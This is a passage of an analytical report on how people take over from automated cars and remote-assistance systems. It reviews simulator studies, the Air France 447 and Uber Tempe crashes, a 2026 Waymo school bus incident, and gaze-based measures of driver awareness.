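Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled took place in real cars. The others used simulators, from desktop screens to full cabins on moving platforms. Simulator quality made no significant difference to the average takeover time. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is mostly between simulators, so it can't show that takeover times in any of them match those on a real road.

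Kuehn and colleagues note that times from simulators correlate well with times from real vehicles, which means that whatever slows people down in one also tends to slow them down in the other. The times themselves can still differ, because the correlation would be perfect even if every driver took exactly twice as long on the road. Zhang and colleagues similarly think that simulators are better at showing what makes drivers slower or faster than at giving the number of seconds.

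Takeover times were shorter in the largest set of road data. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They conclude that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But these records probably come from test drivers whose job was to watch the road and intervene. Such drivers would respond faster than someone looking up from a film in any vehicle, so the difference in times has more to do with who was driving than with the use of simulators.

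Fear of getting hurt should make drivers react faster on a real road than in a simulator, but most other differences make them faster in the simulator. Participants know that a takeover is coming, usually within minutes, and often face several in one session. In the pooled studies, being able to anticipate the request shortened reactions by about half a second, in addition to the second gained from having done a takeover once before. A commuter who last had a takeover request months ago has neither advantage. Participants are also sober and awake unless the experiment requires otherwise, and someone is watching them.

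An alert driver in a hurry may therefore make the first control input about as fast on the road as in a simulator, or faster. The slowest drivers probably take longer on the road than in experiments, which rarely include people such as a driver who has dozed off. There is hardly any road evidence on whether drivers become aware of the situation faster or slower than in a simulator. Drivers in a real car can hear the engine, see depth and turn their heads, none of which the Delft clips allowed, but they may also have to deal with rain on the mirrors and traffic that changes lanes without warning.

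## What goes wrong when a person acts before understanding the situation?

A car travels a long way while its driver is still working out the situation. The table shows how far it goes at a steady speed on a city road and on a motorway, and what a typical driver who was looking at a phone probably knows by then, judging from the experiments in the previous section.

| Time after the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h | What the driver probably knows |
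|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 33 m | 72 m | What is directly ahead |
| 5 s | 83 m | 181 m | Which lanes have cars in them, if the driver has looked |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m | Roughly how many cars are near, and where a hidden pedestrian might step out |
| 20 s | 333 m | 722 m | How far away the cars are, and most of how fast they are going |

The distance a car travels before its driver understands the situation does no harm while the automation is still driving safely, but it matters once the driver takes control. The Tetris players in the German study seem to have taken control about five seconds before they checked a mirror, and a car at 130 km/h travels 181 metres in that time.

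Waiting to understand the situation can also cause a crash. A car that brakes firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h. If the driver starts braking one second after the last moment at which the car could still stop in time, it hits the obstacle at 55 km/h when starting from 60 km/h, and at 81 km/h when starting from 130 km/h. A driver who has just taken over therefore has to choose between acting with a poor understanding of the road and waiting to understand it better, which leaves less distance to stop.

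### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested how two extra seconds of warning affect what drivers do when they take over from an automated car. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees did a visual search task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, just as a takeover request sounded. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crash and half were seven. The lane to their left was empty. Another group drove the same route by hand.

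Drivers with a five-second budget reacted sooner than those with a seven-second budget. Those who braked did so after an average of 2.1 seconds rather than 3.1, and drivers first steered after 2.3 seconds rather than 3.7. The five-second group also braked more often and looked less often in the mirrors and over the shoulder. Even with seven seconds, only a minority looked over the shoulder for a car in the mirror's blind spot before changing lanes. A missed check could not cause a crash in this experiment because the researchers had kept the other lane empty.

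In the study, drivers who had five seconds to take over reached an average peak acceleration of 6.8 metres per second squared, compared with 5.7 for those who had seven. Reviews often cite this as evidence that drivers with less time swerve and brake harder, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). The contrast with people driving by hand was clearer. Their peaks averaged 2.9 with five seconds and 1.8 with seven, though these figures are rough because only 13 people drove by hand. Even drivers who had seven seconds to take over handled the car more harshly than manual drivers who had five.

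According to Liang and colleagues' figures for this experiment, drivers with two more seconds spent, on average, about 0.8 of them before acting and left 1.2 for the manoeuvre itself.

### Two seconds, and fifty

Liang and colleagues also list a 2015 experiment by Mok and colleagues at Stanford University that gave some drivers only two seconds to take over. Its 27 participants had no other task and mostly watched the road while a simulated car drove itself at 72 km/h. A voice then announced an emergency and the automation immediately switched off, leaving two, five or eight seconds before the car reached roadworks that closed a lane on a bend. Of the nine people who had two seconds, one drove off the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. Everyone who had five or eight seconds got through the roadworks.

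The paper's abstract describes few of the two-second drivers as safe, which is true only if the six who stayed in their lane are counted as unsafe for their erratic steering. The perfect score at five seconds is weak evidence that five seconds is enough, because even if one driver in ten would fail with that much time, a group of nine would have a 39 per cent chance of showing no failures. These drivers had also been watching the road, so we can infer little from the result about someone who looks up from a film.

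People felt more comfortable with eight seconds to take over than with five, but they drove no better. Some were confused about why the car had handed over control, because they could not yet see the roadworks. An early request gives the driver more time to look, but the reason for it may not be visible yet.

*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, compared 5 seconds of warning with 50 when nothing dangerous was about to happen. The 16 participants sat in a simulated traffic jam at 40 mph, sometimes playing Tetris on a tablet, until the jam cleared and the car handed over control. They could not take control early, so everyone in a condition had the same time to prepare.

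After the long warning, drivers sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, against 60.7 mph after the short one. Pampel and colleagues take this as a sign of better awareness. They may be right, since the road was clear and there was no longer a reason to drive at 40 mph. But they did not ask the drivers what they knew, and it is sensible for a driver who knows little about the surrounding traffic to stay slow for a while. The length of the warning made no significant difference to how steadily people kept their lane or how they visually scanned the road. Surprisingly, only the drivers who had not played Tetris took time to settle in their lane, up to 25 seconds after the short warning. The researchers suggest that the game kept the others more alert, or that the idle drivers had been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation.

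### Why the pooled evidence is weak

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), Weaver and DeLucia pooled 51 experiments. They found only "weak evidence" that drivers take over worse when they have less time to do it. They were more confident that drivers take over worse after doing another task, especially one that occupies the eyes or hands as driving does.

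This is hard to reconcile with the table at the start of this section, which implies that a few seconds make a large difference to what a driver knows. The choice of time budgets probably explains part of the discrepancy. Many of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list compare budgets only two to four seconds apart, such as four seconds and seven. People given less time also hurry, which makes up for some of the lost time. In addition, the usual outcome measures count a lucky lane change as a good one. Weaver and DeLucia still recommend giving drivers more time.

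What a driver can do after first touching the controls may matter as much as how quickly they touch them. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the time budget each study recommended. On average, 6.0 seconds remained, more than twice the 2.65 seconds people took to respond. Another study they describe tested intervals of three, four, five and six seconds after the takeover, and four was the shortest that kept collisions below its researchers' limit.

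### Kinds of takeover error

Some drivers choose the wrong manoeuvre. In Gold's experiment, three of the 15 drivers with a five-second budget stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the next lane was free. Stopping on a motorway avoids the crash ahead but may cause one behind. The Delft students who watched clips of a stationary car also braked when the lane beside them was open.

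Some drivers choose the right manoeuvre without understanding the situation. In *Effect of Alert Presentation Mode and Hazard Direction on Driver Takeover*, Cortens, Nonnecke and Trick gave 87 young drivers a Sudoku puzzle in a simulated automated car and then 2.5 seconds to avoid a hazard. When the hazard was a construction zone straight ahead, 99 per cent took evasive action, compared with 79 per cent when another car veered towards them from the left and 65 per cent when one came from the right. Yet the drivers answered questions about the situation worst after the construction zone. The questions may have been harder in that scenario. A driver can also avoid a construction zone by seeing that the road ahead is closing and turning sharply, without learning anything about the traffic alongside.

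A driver can also decide too late. In *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*, Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h seven seconds, or 233 metres, before they reached a crash site in the middle lane. When cars also blocked the lanes on both sides, eight of the 16 drivers who had been doing a visual task collided with something, as did three or four of the 16 in each of the other two groups. One of those groups had been driving by hand throughout, so the situation was hard even without a takeover.

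But a crash was avoidable. The drivers who took over from the automation first steered or braked after just under three seconds, on average. A driver who brakes at three seconds has 133 metres left and can stop in that distance by slowing at a steady 4.2 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop. Drivers in this situation reached an average peak of more than 8 metres per second squared, so they could brake hard enough. Many of those who crashed probably braked too gently at first, or spent the first seconds looking for a gap that wasn't there.

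Overcorrecting can make a car slide because braking and steering share the grip of the same tyres. A car that slows at 6 metres per second squared while swerving at 5 needs √(6² + 5²), or about 7.8, from its tyres. They can provide that on a dry road, but on a wet one they may provide only about 5, which is less than the average peak of 6.8 among drivers in Gold's study who had five seconds to take over. Once the car slides, the driver has to correct the slide as well as avoid the obstacle. Drivers tend to make their first corrections too large after a long automated drive, so they reach the limit of grip sooner.

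### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 had far more time than any of these drivers, and the aircraft was flying normally when they took over. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

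An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The main account of the Air France Flight 447 crash is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the crew could see or hear |
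|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects at about 35,000 feet | An alarm, and airspeed readings that suddenly fall |
| First 15 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the other notes that they have lost the speeds | Two brief stall warnings |
| 46 s | The aircraft has climbed towards 38,000 feet and is starting to stall | A stall warning that continues for almost a minute; some airspeed readings are back |
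| About 1 min 35 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up | A rapidly falling altimeter; the stall warning stops |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board | A stall warning that has come and gone during the descent |

The cockpit had no display of the angle between the wings and the air, which would have shown the stall directly. The stall warning was also misleading at very low measured airspeeds. The computers rejected the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the stall was deeper than ever. When the pilot eased the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the crew could have thought that this correct action was causing the stall.

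For the first few seconds, the crew needed to do very little. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is mainly to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust until the readings return. BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the slides that accompanied its findings, describes a sequence that began with the blocked probes, followed by control inputs that destabilised the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the missing speeds with that procedure. The investigators also found that the crew never identified the stall, so they never made the inputs that could have ended it.

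Young's complaint about the phrase "lost situational awareness" applies here, since the phrase doesn't explain why the pilot pulled the nose up or why nobody acted on a warning that sounded for almost a minute. It also describes the captain poorly, because he had no awareness of this situation to lose. When he walked into the cockpit, the aircraft was already falling and the warning was about to stop, and he had less than three minutes to work out what was happening from displays that two colleagues had failed to make sense of. It would be more useful to ask whether crews who can see the wings' angle to the airflow recognise a stall sooner, which investigators can test in a simulator.

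Saying that someone "lost awareness" can also shift blame from the design to the person. Pampel and colleagues cite Sidney Dekker's objection that attributing accidents to one person's loss of awareness is too limiting. They also cite Paul Salmon and colleagues (2016), who argued that the whole system lost awareness on Air France 447, starting with the aircraft's own equipment. This account includes the frozen probes and the confusing warning. But saying that the system lost awareness explains no more than saying the pilots did, unless the analysis identifies which part failed to pass on which information. The BEA's report identifies many of these failures without using the phrase, and also discusses the pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude and the absence of any clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

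### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver on board to watch the road and take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

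According to the NTSB, the safety driver had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph. When she looked up, it was already too late to prevent the collision, because at that speed the car travels 17 metres in a second and needs about 22 metres of firm braking to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly. If she had looked up three seconds before impact and braked within a second and a half, the car would have stopped in time.

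The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that would have shown where she was heading. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Once the software predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The alert to the driver sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact. METRO Magazine reported from the board's meeting that Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

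The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road, which it attributed to her being distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes, and criticised the company for doing too little about "automation complacency", the kind of label that Dekker and Hollnagel had attacked.

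The investigators established where the driver was looking and for how long, which anyone can check against the video. Saying that she "lost awareness" would be a weaker account because it describes a state of mind instead. It would also make her sound like the Air France crew, who were trying to understand their situation and failed, when she wasn't looking at the road at all.

The objection about blame is harder to settle here because the driver chose to look at her phone. Prosecutors charged her and not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Uber had given one person the task that Bainbridge considered unsuited to people, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and then removed equipment that might have caught her lapse. If the car had given an alert when its sensors first detected Herzberg, a driver who responded in 2.25 seconds, the average for urgent takeovers,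 would have had nearly 60 metres to stop. At that point, though, the software had not yet identified Herzberg as a person or determined that she was crossing, so a car that gave such early alerts would also have warned its driver about many things that never entered its path.

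## What changes when the person is not on the spot?

The Uber safety driver in Tempe could have seen the road by raising her head. A person who takes over from an office sees only what the cameras and data link provide, and starts watching partway through the situation. In remote driving, that person must then control a moving car. In remote assistance, the car has usually stopped before it sends a request for help, so the person may have more than eight seconds to think.

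### What the link leaves out

A driver in a car feels it slow down, lean and tilt. Linkov and Vanžura point out that a remote driver can't feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, and can't hear an engine that is starting to fail. Instruments can show some of this, but checking a speedometer means looking away from the road. A moving seat could restore some of these sensations. The evidence they cite is mixed. Feedback of this kind seems to help operators judge a vehicle's motion, but one study found no significant difference in drivers' awareness between cars with more and less feedback.

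Cameras may leave gaps between their views, bad weather can weaken the signal, and a camera may adjust slowly when the car goes from bright sunlight into a tunnel. A flat screen also gives weaker depth cues. But a good set of cameras covers places that a driver would have to turn round to see, and in research that Linkov and Vanžura cite, operators with more cameras recognised objects from further away.

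A remote operator also has to keep track of two places, the road and the desk. If the traffic on the screen stops moving, the operator has to work out whether the cars have stopped or the video has frozen.

A remote assistant also has not seen what happened before the call. A driver who looks up from a phone after forty minutes on a motorway at least knows the type of road, the weather and how heavy the traffic has been. The assistant may know none of this, and may have been looking at a street in another city a few seconds earlier.

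### Delay, and why remote drivers go slowly

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which is not a Senate committee report, gives the results. It lists these one-way delays for data travelling between a vehicle and its remote staff, with a dash where it gives no figure.

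| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff overseas | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

A remote driver sees the road late, and the steering or braking command then takes time to reach the car. Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the driver needs one second to react, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, the car travels about 33 metres between the moment a danger appears and the moment it stops, including nearly 7 metres due to the delays. At 10 mph, it travels about 8 metres, including just over 2 due to the delays.

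Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who turns the wheel sees no change at first, may turn it further, and then finds the car has swung too far. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

This helps explain why companies that allow remote driving restrict it to very low speeds. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* quotes Tesla's letter to the senator, in which the company says remote staff are authorised to take direct control in rare cases, after all other help has failed. According to TechSpot, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its ordinary remote agents never steer or drive. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US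 robotaxi operations* reports that only a separate US team, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

A speed limit of 10 mph shortens the stopping distance, but it doesn't help someone standing in a gap between two cameras' fields of view when the car starts to move.

### What ten people noticed in silent video

Mutzenich and colleagues studied what people notice in video of a road when nobody prompts them with detailed questions. They filmed a 21.8-mile drive in southern England and cut the recording into eight silent clips of motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. Ten people watched the clips on their own computers and imagined they were driving. After each clip, they said aloud what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

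The participants were good at working out what things meant. In one clip, the car followed a delivery van. All ten people mentioned the van, and some reasoned that its driver was looking for an address and would probably stop often. They understood that a row of parked cars left room for only one line of traffic. They also commented when they saw no hazards, and one person said they expected nothing to happen. Such comments might earn no credit under a standard list of SAGAT questions, yet a remote assistant often has to judge whether anything is in the way.

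They were less reliable about speed, and some misjudged it. One person decided there was enough time to get through a green light before it changed. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a remote driver who thought so might have accelerated, and might have been wrong about the time.

People also remembered things that the video hadn't shown. One described a second roundabout that did not exist, and another described a car flashing its lights. A third said he had indicated before passing some parked vehicles, although the video could not show whether the car had indicated. He had apparently assumed what drivers normally do. Such guesses are usually right, so people may not notice when they are wrong. A remote assistant could similarly "remember" checking a side road that the camera never showed.

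The ten people differed a lot in how much they said, with one reporting 90 per cent less than another. Some of that variation probably comes from how people talk. But a few never mentioned a refuse lorry abandoned on the verge, even though its driver might have been walking along the road ahead. Half the clips included a rear view in the corner of the screen, which made no clear difference. One person said she had concentrated on the road ahead and hardly remembered looking at the rear view.

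The study had only ten participants and did not time them, so it shows what kinds of things people notice and get wrong in video, but not how often or how quickly. The participants also watched a small, low-resolution picture and had no decisions to make. Remote assistants may do better than drivers in some respects. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected hazards faster when watching a video than when driving, probably because they had nothing else to do.

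If the pattern holds, a remote operator watching video can tell what things are and what people are doing better than they can judge how fast those things and people are moving. That is a reason to prefer remote assistance to remote driving, since an assistant can leave speeds and distances to the car's sensors.

### Answering for a car that has stopped

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its remote specialists can offer only information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. In a typical exchange described in Motional's letter, a car meets an unusual arrangement of traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops safely and sends its remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The car then carries out the agreed plan if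 its own sensors show that it can do so safely. The agent sees through the car's outside cameras and sensors but has no sound from the cabin, so would not hear a passenger shout that a child was crossing.

In this arrangement, the agent can keep looking until the scene makes sense. The pressure to answer comes from other sources, such as the employer or drivers waiting behind the car. Motional measures agents' performance partly by the time it takes to connect and resolve a request. That gives the company a reason to make its tools faster, but could also encourage agents to answer before they are sure.

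In his letter, Markey asked how long a person takes to start helping after a car requests it, and how long the car then takes to act. The figures in his office's report are network delays, which measure how old the picture is, not how long the agent spends looking at it. The Delft motorway clips offer a rough guide to the looking time because their viewers, like a remote operator, watched traffic on a screen and had no other task to stop first. The viewers needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were, and longer to judge their speeds.

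An assistant who only has to say whether a road is closed should need less time than that. One who has to work out why a policeman is shouting may need more, because the reason could be something that happened before the call. If an agent takes seven seconds, cutting the network delay from 250 to 150 milliseconds each way shortens the exchange from 7.5 to 7.3 seconds, less than 3 per cent. Markey's office writes that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation, which is a good argument about remote driving but a weaker one about a stationary car, where a hurried answer is probably more dangerous than a slow connection.

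Each agent also has to serve many cars. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the whole fleet were on the road and each agent helped one car at a time, each car could get an average of at most 84 seconds of an agent's attention per hour.

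Requests may also arrive together. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city, 300 cars ask for help at once, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy agents would reach the last cars after two minutes, when each agent had already answered four other questions. Research on whether people lose awareness when they run several vehicles at once is inconclusive. Linkov and Vanžura cite one study that suggests they do and another that found no significant drop.

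All seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often remote staff step in. Even a rough number would help outsiders estimate how busy those staff are, although it would be hard to interpret. As Waymo has argued to California's regulator, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

The mix of questions is changing as the software improves. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 per cent now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going round objects. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, because once the software can handle a badly parked van, the cases that nobody has found a way to automate make up a larger share of the agent's work.

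### Who answers, and what the companies disclose

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's letter describes shifts of under eight hours of paid time, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility's schedule better fits the research on how attention declines during monitoring, though an agent who gets frequent questions has a less monotonous job than someone watching for a rare failure.

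Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote assistants overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Markey's office objects because road rules vary between countries. The objection has some force for questions that depend on a rule, since not every country requires drivers to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. But requiring a US licence would be a crude remedy, because a licence doesn't show that someone can recognise such a bus on a screen. Waymo could test that skill directly, wherever the agent works.

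The senator also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote help had contributed to. Motional said it had had none. May Mobility treated the information as confidential and referred him to the crash reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Aurora repeated that its specialists only advise. These answers are too uneven to use for estimating how often a remote person makes a crash more likely or prevents one.

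On the day the report came out, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he was drafting legislation on remote staff and had asked NHTSA to investigate.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubted this because of an incident in Texas a few weeks before he wrote to them.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. In the United States, other vehicles have to stop for these signals until the bus has finished. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

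An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The events that followed took place in this order:

1. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another passenger vehicle passed, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
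5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined a cause and does not say on its page what the agent saw, how long the agent looked or how certain the car's software was.

The bus was across a turning lane and another traffic lane from where the car had stopped. The stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the car, so a camera facing them should have had a reasonable view, though passing vehicles might have blocked it briefly. A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still picture or a stuttering video could have shown it unlit, but that would not have hidden the arms. A frozen or badly degraded picture might explain the answer. An ordinary network delay would not, because Waymo's usual delay for its US staff is 150 milliseconds and the arms were still out when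 the car drove past.

The time between the question and the answer is just as uncertain, since the one vehicle that went by could have taken two seconds or twenty. It would also help to know what the agent had been doing just before, and whether other cars were waiting.

The car's software had evidently allowed for a loading school bus, because the car stopped and then sent the agent a question about one. Investigators could learn from the car's logs whether the software had detected the lights, the arms or any children, and how much of that it passed on to the agent. If the software had detected the arms but the agent's screen did not show them, the fault would lie partly in the display.

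The question also combines two, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so it is unclear which part the agent was rejecting with "No." It also leaves out what the agent would do in the car's place. An agent shown the whole scene and asked "is it safe and legal to go?" might have looked for children, or noticed the arms first. A narrow question saves time, but it directs the agent's attention to whatever the software has already picked out. If the agent saw the four vehicles that had already driven past, the agent could have inferred that the bus was not loading.

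So the agent may have misread a clear picture, received a poor one, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. Only some of these would be failures of situational awareness, and each would need a different remedy. Being on the spot did not guarantee a better decision either. The other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had drivers with a direct view of it, who may not have noticed the signals, or may have noticed and not cared.

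The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance. In Motional's example, a car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if it leads into an object. It is much harder for the car to check an answer about what a signal means if it requested help because it could not work that out itself. Whether it should have driven because of one "No" depends on how the designers weighed the answer, as well as on what the agent knew.

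### Before and after January

A driverless car can pass a stopped school bus for reasons other than a remote agent's mistake. Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin for passing school buses between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses, and said the company refused.

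Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the software could classify a car stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road. That concerns software from before November, so it doesn't explain the January case, but it describes a software error that occurred without any person's involvement.

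The violations continued after the recall. The NTSB's page mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the investigators added one from 25 March. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA announced in November 2026 that it was examining whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

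These reports don't establish how many of the other cars had sent a question to a person first. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing at the cause before then. Koopman also expected the report's recommendations to matter more to the industry than whom to blame. For remote assistance, the most useful finding would be a record of what was on the agent's screen, and for how long, before the agent answered.

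## Can the machine tell whether the person is ready, and help them get there?

A car with a fixed time budget gives the same eight seconds to a driver who has been watching the road as to one who is absorbed in a film. If the car could estimate how much each driver knew about the traffic situation, it could warn the second driver earlier, slow down or delay the handover. It has to make that estimate without interrupting the driver, because traffic can't be paused while the driver answers questions.

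### From a camera to a score

A camera facing the driver can track the eyelids, head direction and gaze, and sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect hands and feet. Liang and colleagues compared the signals that a car might use to predict takeover time. They rate wheel and pedal sensors as widely validated, and gaze cameras and wearable heart-rate monitors as promising but still emerging. The heart-rate monitors also pick up a lot of noise.

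To estimate what a driver has noticed, software has to match the driver's gaze to objects on the road. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (2022), Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues did this with 20 people in a simulator. Each driver first looked at a series of targets for 40 seconds so the software could learn how that person's eye and head positions corresponded to points on the screens. During the drive, the software drew a small circle around the estimated gaze point on an image in which every pixel carried a label such as "vehicle" or "road". Whatever filled most of the circle counted as the object the driver was looking at. The simulator supplied the labels, but a real car would have to work them out and would sometimes get them wrong.

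The software then compared what the driver had looked at with what the driver should have looked at. Each object scored 0 if the driver missed it, 0.5 if they detected it and 1 if they comprehended it. Nearby objects counted double. The awareness score was the driver's total divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose that in the roadworks scene the cones and the faster car in the next lane count double, and a lorry far ahead counts once. The highest possible total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A driver who comprehends the cones, detects the car and misses the lorry gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, or 60 per cent. A driver who comprehends the cones and the lorry but never looks in the mirror also gets 60 per cent (2 + 0 + 1 = 3), but could pull out in front of the car they have not seen.

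### Training a model on what people knew

Another approach is to record people's eye movements, test what they know about the scene, and train a program to predict their test scores from the eye movements. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2022) did this in *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time During Takeover* with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The data came from about 30 people who watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then rebuilt the scene from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were wrong by about 0.1 on average. They correlated with the measured scores at about 0.7, so they accounted for roughly half of the variation.

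That is a good result for a method that doesn't require questioning the driver, but some of it may come from differences in clip length. People who watch for 20 seconds know more than people who watch for one second, and their eyes also stop in more places. *Modeling Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Takeover Using Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2026) lists the number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something), total looking time and the number of switches between areas as strong predictors of awareness. All three tend to rise with viewing time, so a model could do fairly well just by measuring how long a person had watched. A harder test would compare people who had all watched for five seconds.

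At the University of Waterloo, Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, tested a single measure of how widely drivers spread their gaze. They divided the view into six areas: the road ahead, three mirrors, the dashboard and everything else. If *p* is the share of time a driver spends looking at one area, the entropy of the gaze is

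entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*),

where Σ means adding up the result for all six areas. A driver who looks only at the road scores 0, and one who looks at all six areas equally scores about 2.58.

The 48 drivers each completed eight simulated drives and answered two SAGAT questions after each one, for a score between 0 and 2. Entropy was significantly related to the score only after the driver had noticed the hazard, not in the ten seconds before the takeover request or between the request and noticing the hazard. The relationship therefore appears too late to help a car decide when to issue the request.

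For that last period, Ding and colleagues report that entropy explained 94.9 per cent of the variation in scores. But judging by their statistics, they fitted the line to only five points, apparently one average for each possible score, although the experiment had nearly 400 drives. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual drives, and a car would have to deal with those differences. The fitted line also rises from the worst score to the best as entropy goes from 0.97 to 1.07. For a driver who divides the rest of the time equally between one mirror and the dashboard, that increase means looking at the road 75 per cent of the time instead of 78 per cent. It would be hard to tell two such drivers apart with a camera during a takeover of a few seconds.

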